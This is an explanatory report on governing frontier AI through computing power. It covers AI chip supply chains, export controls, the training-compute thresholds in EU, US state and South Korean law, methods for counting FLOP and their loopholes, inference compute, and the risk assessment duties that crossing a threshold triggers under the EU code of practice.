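# Governing frontier AI through computing power: thresholds, risk assessment, verification and enforcement

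## What compute governance is and why chips are the point of control

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power needed to build and run it. A government that wants to know who is training the most capable models, or to stop some of those developers, can look for the chips. Chips are easier to find than a finished model, which is a computer file, because they sit in large buildings, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. The European Union already attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Researchers have proposed going much further, up to treaties under which rival states would check each other's data centres.

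### The basic terms

"Compute" means both the computing power that goes into a model and the chips that supply it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run uses a total number of FLOP, while a chip or cluster of chips has a speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). People often confuse the two measures, which differ in the same way as distance and speed.

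The Nvidia H100, the AI chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Ten thousand of them at full speed would perform 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's current legal threshold, in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run well below full speed, and at 40% the same job takes about a month. A cluster a tenth of the size would take ten times as long. A limit on a run's total FLOP therefore does not limit the size of anyone's cluster, and a developer under a limit on cluster FLOP/s can still train a large model by running the cluster for longer.

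An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Many people call all such chips GPUs, after the graphics processors they descend from, and "accelerator" is another common name. Nvidia's chips compete with designs from AMD, Google and Amazon. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match them. The unit is rough, since two chips of equal speed can have very different memory, but it lets analysts count a mixed stock of hardware and estimate how much electricity it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, puts the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts.

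AI chips are used for training, post-training and inference. In training, a model processes vast amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the many billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that much later work relies on, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote that post-training typically needs much less compute than the main training run. That is no longer a safe assumption, because developers have since begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Inference uses little compute per answer but an enormous amount in total. The survey cites estimates, some years old now, that it made up 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use and 90%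 of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. Because the same chips can do all three jobs, a regulator cannot tell what the chips in a building are computing just by counting them.

### Why regulators look at chips

Compute is a useful point of control only if developers need a lot of it to build leading models. So far they have needed more every year. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. They had reason to, because a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, and it is much less reliable for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

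The survey then names four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable because a large cluster needs tens of thousands of chips, heavy cooling, a power connection and building permits. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip running one job is unavailable for another. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in a few firms. Sastry and colleagues scored the other inputs to AI, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties.

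| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements come from people who favour taking compute seriously, and individual cells are open to dispute. Detectability in particular is weaker than "high" suggests. By the survey's own account, an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres hold ordinary hardware, so finding the building does not show whether it contains AI chips. Still, it is hard to think of another column that would rate better overall.

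The most important contrast is between chips and trained models, which are much harder to control. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Weights can leave a company through a hack, through an insider or because the company publishes them, and no authority can then recall them. The US government similarly tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Running one copy of a model also takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips.

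Sastry and colleagues argue that governments must regulate the development of AI as well as its use, because regulators would never find every copy in use. The harm a model does also need not be in proportion to the scale of its use. A single small deployment could produce the design of a pathogen, and that design could then spread as information without the model. This argument also reveals a weakness in compute controls, which are strong before and during training but much weaker once the weights are outside the developer's control. A framework that acts late therefore loses most of its effect. Some control remains even then, because serving millions of users still takes thousands of chips in data centres. The controls also don't cover specialised models that are dangerous at low compute, which Sastry and colleagues leave to other kinds of regulation.

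### Who makes the chips

A leading AI chip has three main components. Logic dies do the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the logic dies and supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, traces each component to its makers. For the four leading American chip designers, TSMC of Taiwan makes the logic dies and packages the chips using a method called CoWoS, while SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the memory. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that builds these machines.

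Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of all advanced chip fabrication. Most of that output is not for AI, because phone and PC chips are made on the same production lines. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, but they took over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured by value. The Components Explorer puts their share of packaging at 80% to 85% after TSMC expanded, still far above their share of logic dies. AI hardware would therefore be easier for a regulator to monitor at packaging lines and HBM plants, which produce little else, than at logic factories, where inspectors would have to pick out AI chips from a much larger number of phone processors.

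Supply is also short. All three HBM makers were effectively sold out in May 2026, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage was likely to last through 2027. Packaging supply had eased during 2025, but in July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Wei was answering a question about Intel, whose EMIB technology competes with CoWoS. Scarcity probably helps a regulator a little, because a secret buyer has to compete for parts that well-known customers have already booked.

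The figure of three memory makers needs qualifying because of developments in China. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing two people familiar with the plans, reports that the Chinese memory company CXMT intends to start producing HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's B300, even though as little as 20% of the chips it makes are usable. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) gives a range of 20% to 30%, against around 70% at SK Hynix, and a start within two months of late October. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported that a month later no Chinese maker had HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed source.

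How long the concentration will last is disputed. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the window is narrowing, and that some of the hardware features a treaty would need could take about as long to develop and spread as the window has left. The memory news is consistent with either view. A 20% yield, which means discarding four chips in five, is very bad for a business, but a government that cares more about independence than cost can accept it. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, monitoring TSMC and ASML will reveal nothing about it, and other countries will see inside Chinese factories only if China agrees.

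### Trade controls, safety laws and treaties

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, who wrote on the subject in 2018, as among the first to notice compute's relevance to governance. Governments came to it through trade policy. On 7 October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, along with much of the equipment for making them, and it updated the rules a year later. In March 2023, Shavit (2023) examined how a government could enforce rules on large training runs at home, and how countries could verify each other's compliance with an agreement, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Shavit proposed combining records kept by the chips, evidence kept by developers and monitoring of the supply chain, and much of the later work on verification builds on this proposal.

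In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a February 2024 survey, Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, universities and research institutes argued more broadly that compute could help governments see who is building what, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. They disagreed about which of the measures they described were desirable. They also warned that careless versions would threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they advised leaving small-scale computing alone.

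This history combines three settings that work differently. A national safety law binds developers and operators within a state's jurisdiction. It usually counts the FLOP used in a training run, and the state can enforce it through courts, fines and demands for documents. Export controls bind sellers. They restrict sales by chip performance and the buyer's country, to keep computing power from a rival, so an approved buyer can train a reckless model without violating them. An international agreement binds states, and the government that would otherwise do the inspecting may be the one suspected of cheating. Evidence that satisfies a domestic regulator may therefore be worthless to a rival state.

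People confuse the settings partly because a single measure can belong to more than one. Biden's order, for example, was mostly a safety measure, but it also required cloud companies to identify foreign customers. This closed a gap in the export controls, since Chinese firms that could not buy chips could still rent them. Measures in one setting can also undermine those in another. Critics say the export controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would reduce the concentration of chip production that a future treaty would depend on. Others answer that China was already building its own industry long before October 2022. Both claims can be true, because the controls may have sped up an effort that was already under way.

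### The parts of a framework

Any complete framework has five parts. A threshold sets the amount of compute above which duties begin, so that the rules exempt small developers and university laboratories. Anyone above the threshold submits a declaration of what chips they have, where the chips are and what they are used to compute. A risk assessment evaluates whether the model is dangerous, which the amount of compute alone cannot settle. Verification checks the declaration against evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever made it. Enforcement stops or punishes breaches.

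The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines how some of these could connect. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. The board, a group of independent scientists, considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

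Ansari reviewed the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's voluntary arrangements and found that all three relied on compute figures reported by developers. None had established an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Self-reporting may be tolerable within a country, where a company that lies risks prosecution, but it gives states very little basis for trusting figures from another country.

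Most of the technical difficulty therefore lies in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and they derive three tasks from it. The first is to ensure that no monitored facility uses its declared chips to break the rules. The second is to monitor new chips from the moment they leave the factory, so that none go missing on the way to a declared data centre. The third is to find undeclared compute, meaning existing chips that nobody has reported to the verifier.

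Because chips are made in a few factories that are easy to watch, new chips are much easier to monitor, but this doesn't help with the millions already sold. The search for undeclared compute also depends on how completely new chips are monitored. If every new chip is monitored, the search can be a single large effort at the start of an agreement, because no new hardware can reach hidden sites afterwards. If some new chips escape monitoring, the search has to continue indefinitely.

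Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that keeping declared chips within the rules received the most attention. They expect the search for undeclared compute to fail first, because hidden sites get harder to find as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks. Lowering the threshold does not make declared chips harder to monitor. Their analysis covers only the technical feasibility of governing purpose-built AI chips. It leaves out consumer graphics cards, and it also leaves out legal and political resistance, which they acknowledge may become an obstacle before any technical limit does.

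## Compute thresholds: how they are set, counted and outgrown

A compute threshold determines which developers have to declare anything. Most thresholds now in law are based on the total FLOP used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ in Europe and 10²⁶ in California, New York and South Korea. Reaching the higher threshold takes ten times as much computation, and roughly ten times as much chip time, electricity and money.

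### The lines in law

| Law | Training compute | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ FLOP (guideline) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the developer can contest the label | Same dates |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | In force since January 2026 |
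| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue test | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | Other criteria, such as state-of-the-art technology | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |

The lower European threshold comes from guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, or weights). The figure is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules for general-purpose models even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can do only one narrow task.

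The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ line. The Commission presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The developer can argue otherwise, using benchmark results or forecasts, but carries the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line. The Commission considers that they can know this before training starts, since companies allocate the chips for a big run well in advance.

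The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this part. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 29 May, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as the National Law Review reported, so the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

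In the United States, President Biden's order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold for training and a second threshold for clusters. As Ansari notes in the paper on hardware-level governance, cloud companies had to report any cluster with fast enough networking that was capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at full speed. The order is no longer in force, but the state laws that followed kept its training threshold and dropped the one for clusters.

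As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The governor and legislators had already agreed to replace the spending test, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. They replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that trains one model above 10²⁶ operations is now a "frontier developer", and one that also earns more than $500 million a year is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the final law keeps the compute threshold.

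Congress may yet override the state thresholds. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would preempt state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft would also override state AI laws and, in exchange, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both bills were still drafts in September.

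South Korea set its compute threshold in a decree under its AI Basic Act (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Compute is only one of several criteria, and a model has to meet all of them, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. That guide mistakenly gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, a speed that would take 100 billion H100s, instead of a total of 10²⁶ operations.

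### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. The first starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

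Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P has to be the number used per token.

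The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak the chips reach. The Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. With a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. By the same formula, Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s running at 40% of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s peak would take about 26 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips for roughly ten weeks.

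*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the two methods for 23 models and found that their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. It recommended that developers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would typically be within about 18% of either estimate.

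The Commission instead lets developers choose any method that in their best judgement is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵. This matters little for most models, because the thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart, but a lot for a company that has planned a run to finish just under one. Asking for both figures would have given developers little extra work, and a large mismatch between them is one of the few signs of undercounting that a regulator can spot without an on-site inspection.

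The rules also differ slightly in what counts as an operation. The Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer cannot lower its count by switching to faster, less precise arithmetic. California and New York count integer operations too. Heim and Koessler (2024) prefer the word "operations" in *Training Compute Thresholds* because the field might move away from floating-point numbers.

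### What goes into the total

Both formulas are easy to apply, but deciding which compute to include is much harder. The EU counts "cumulative" compute, which the Commission generally takes to include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines then specify which common cases count.

| Activity | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
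| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including samples the developer threw away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training weights that the developer later merges or reuses | Yes |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other helpers | No |
| Safety evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

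Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The student gains much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute, and the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the student's total. Generating the parent's outputs presumably does count, as private synthetic data, but takes little compute by comparison. A company could therefore train an enormous parent, keep it in-house and sell a student that is well below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can still designate such a student by decision, but only if it becomes aware of the model.

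Public data is exempt because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from the rest of the internet. A company could exploit the exemption by publishing a synthetic dataset before training on it, but few would hand their best training data to competitors, so the loophole is probably narrow.

With merging, by contrast, the compute count overstates capability. If a developer trains two models separately and averages their weights, the compute of both counts, although the result is not twice as capable. Erben and colleagues worry that rules like this discourage developers from using useful techniques without making anyone safer. They also warn that any fixed definition encourages developers to design models that meet its wording but defeat its purpose, so the regulator has to keep rewriting it.

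Reinforcement learning has made it more urgent to decide whether post-training should count toward a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only the main pre-training run. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, that research on scaling described pre-training alone, and that customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would require endless recounting. The first reason has since weakened. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, put supervised fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training for Llama 3 405B, but they cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of its budget for the reasoning model R1 on post-training. They recommend counting by default everything that feeds into weight updates, and add that they would not have predicted the shift toward post-training a year earlier.

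Reinforcement learning also makes the 6PD formula unreliable. The model produces many attempts at a task, the developer's software scores them, and training then uses the scores. The formula counts the compute used for the training step but not for generating the attempts. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, generating one move by self-play took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took 10¹¹, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

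When the original developer keeps improving a model, the additional compute is added to the model's training total. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If that company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose one, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

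Under the one-third rule, a company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B becomes a provider only if it uses more than about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the model's original training compute. It could therefore use 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the threshold itself, without becoming a provider. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, usually for a tiny fraction of the cost. The rule spares thousands of small firms from pointless paperwork, but it does very little to catch dangerous modifications. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning.

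### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, but they call training compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. They defend it as an inexpensive first filter that picks out models for a closer look. Precautions should then be based on evaluations of the model itself. They think compute suits this purpose better than any alternative because it rises with both capability and cost, which keeps the burden off small developers. A cloud company can also check it without seeing the developer's secrets, and a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold generally ends up with a weaker model.

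Timing seems to me the most persuasive argument for using compute, because no rival measure is available as early. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but nobody can test the model's abilities or count its users until the model exists.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make the legal version of this argument in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies have to guess whether a statute on "advanced systems" applies to them, but a numerical threshold lets both them and regulators check. Pistillo and colleagues also expect compute to matter where no statute mentions it. A court deciding a negligence case could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm, and an agency could consider the size of a run when assessing a threat to national security.

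Pistillo and colleagues add that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Other researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. Pistillo and colleagues answer that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, since a sum is either right or wrong. Even if they are right, their argument supports looking closely at large models in general, but gives no reason to start at 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 10²⁴.

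The agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Heim co-wrote the work with Koessler, the legal article, the study for the Commission and the 2024 survey by Sastry and colleagues.

### Why a fixed number goes stale

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher and the best-known critic of compute thresholds, argued in 2024 that they are shortsighted. According to the summary in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that much of what a model can do depends on how people use it after training. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Their reply works against the claim that compute is a bad measure of risk, because a threshold used as a filter need not measure risk precisely, but it works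 less well against the worry about models that the filter lets through, since nobody is obliged to look at them.

How many models the threshold lets through depends largely on algorithmic efficiency. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every nine months. If that rate has held for the three years since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the compute needed has halved four times, and a developer could now match a 10²⁵ FLOP model of that time with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If leading training runs grew four- to fivefold a year over the same period, they would now use 64 to 125 times as much compute.

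A fixed compute threshold therefore catches more and more models that are far behind the leaders, and it misses new models that have the abilities legislators were worried about but were trained with less compute.

The efficiency gains are uneven across tasks, which limits this argument. Erben and colleagues describe a standard test of school mathematics on which scoring 80% used to require a model of about 34 billion parameters. With carefully made training data, a model of 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% for about 2% extra compute. Small models of this kind seem less flexible across subjects than large ones. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because compute predicts a model's average score over many tasks fairly well but its score on any single task poorly, and a model that is good at only one dangerous task may still be dangerous.

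### The inference gap

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute each time it runs, which adds nothing to the training total. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or produce a hundred answers from which software picks the best. It can also work as an agent, with tools and a memory, on a task that takes hours.

Ansari compared the EU Act, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary arrangements in September 2026 and found that none of them addressed inference. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative, and the amount of training compute that inference can replace surely varies by task. It should be greatest where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because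 generating a hundred attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which one is right.

The EU addresses inference to a limited extent. The Commission counts inference that produces private training data, and it expects developers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing them for as long as they are in use. Heavy use of inference by a model already above the threshold therefore falls under its continuing risk assessment. The gap remains for models below the threshold, whose developers have no such assessment to update.

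A threshold for inference would be hard to design. Total inference compute mostly measures popularity, so a chatbot that answers a billion questions about recipes would rank far above a small cluster that spends a month on one pathogen. A limit on the compute spent on a single task would track the danger more closely, but the provider would have to link requests and monitor what customers are doing. Ansari notes that this intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring training runs does. A customer could also split one task across several accounts to stay under the limit.

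Ansari then rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. This rating means only that a major provider runs the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it, and it assumes that the provider cooperates. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable state running its own models. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove its built-in safeguards. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

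### How many models are above each line

Counts are rough because many developers no longer publish how much compute they use for training. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) relays Epoch AI's figure of more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in May 2026. The website took the figure from another outlet, not directly from Epoch AI, so it deserves little weight on its own. But it is consistent with *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, in which Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass this threshold in the coming months. A fair summary is that a few dozen models are above the threshold and the number is rising. Erben and colleagues thought thresholds worked best when they singled out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

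There is even less evidence on how many models exceed California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. When South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model met its criteria, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Those criteria include more than compute, so a model could have reached 10²⁶ operations without meeting them. A developer that matched Llama 3.1's scale in mid-2024 and then kept to fourfold annual growth would have reached 1.5 × 10²⁶ a year later. The number of models above California's threshold is therefore probably small but not zero, and only the developers know it exactly.

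### Moving the line or changing the trigger

The simplest fix is to update the number, which the Commission can do through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶, with reviews twice a year. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April, Bertuzzi reported, the Commission had still not committed to a change.

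People who want to update the threshold disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it: experience may show that models just above it are fairly harmless, society may adapt, and cheaper computing brings ever smaller companies into scope. The right answer depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to see the newest models early, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the leading models. If they want to catch every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, it should fall, and there would soon be more models above it than any regulator's staff could handle.

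Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the frontier, for instance at a tenth of the largest known training run. This fits the EU Act fairly well, because the Act already defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models and fixes only the number. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's caseload steadier and would not need a vote each time it changed. But it would depend on a figure that companies prefer to keep secret, and a developer planning a run could not be sure where the threshold would be when the run ended. Models would also drop out of scope without becoming any less capable. If someone completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would move to 10²⁶ and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it.

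Triggers based on capability come closer to what regulators care about. The Commission may add benchmarks to the Act's test, and a law could cover any model that passes, for example, a set of tests on cyberattacks. But a developer has to build the model before anyone can test it, and a poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A compromise is "effective compute", which adjusts a FLOP total for improvements in algorithms. It would keep thresholds from going stale if anyone could calculate it reliably, but that means retraining models with and without each improvement, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. They ask whether regulators could pay for a few such experiments themselves. According to LexisNexis's report on the Commission's note, the Commission lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk in the same year that it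 kept the compute review near the top of its list.

New York's abandoned spending test had some advantages. Auditors know how to check company accounts, and a fixed sum automatically buys more computation as chips get cheaper. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law's two tests were of similar size when legislators wrote them. But a company that owns its chips has some freedom in how it calculates a training run's cost, and one with cheap electricity or a favourable cloud contract would pay less for the same model.

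The revenue test that replaced it applies to companies rather than models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the best reasons for this change in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that risk comes from how a company's models, hardware and decision-making interact, and that a model can do harm without being released, for example if thieves steal it or staff use it internally. Auditors who examine models one at a time would miss these risks. A company-level rule also copes better with distillation, merging and constant updates, because it depends less on where one model ends and the next begins.

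However, revenue is a poor way to decide which companies face the heavier duties. Under the California and New York laws, a well-funded laboratory with no products could train one of the most capable models in the world and escape those duties because it earns nothing. Both laws also still rely on a count of operations, since a company becomes a frontier developer only by training a model with more than 10²⁶ of them, and the company does the counting itself.

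## The risk assessment that a threshold triggers

When a model crosses a compute threshold, its developer must assess how dangerous it is and report the findings. Crossing the threshold does not make the model illegal or officially dangerous.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is twenty times the EU threshold and twice California's. Training would take nearly four months on 50,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed. The company earns more than $500 million a year and wants to sell the model in Europe. It has also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The relevant part of the code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A developer that doesn't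 sign has the same legal duties, but has to persuade the Commission that it meets them in some other way. Analysts at Georgetown University's research centre CSET judged that the chapter's minimum standard went far beyond what the industry was already doing.

### Before and during training

The company first notifies the Commission that the training run will cross the threshold. Regulators learn little from the notice about how dangerous the model is, and the company can start the run without waiting for permission. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to show regulators which risky models may be coming and to make companies put enough resources into understanding them. The notice serves the first purpose. For the second, the company must complete a Safety and Security Framework, its policy for assessing and limiting its models' risks, within four weeks of the notice and at least two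 weeks before release.

If the company sends the notice as training begins, the framework is due about three months before the model is finished, so the company has to set its rules for judging the results before seeing them. It can change the rules later, but it has to log the reason for each change. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy of every version of the framework within five business days.

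The framework describes which tests the company will run during training, what level of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will need as the model's abilities grow. It must also include an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Finally, it names who is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. The surest way to comply is to give the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or products.

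During training, the company runs quick, mostly automated tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance. These could be dates, stages of development or amounts of training compute, for example 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If a test showed a jump in the model's hacking ability, the company would have to look more closely. At this stage the company decides internally, and the AI Office would normally learn of the results only later.

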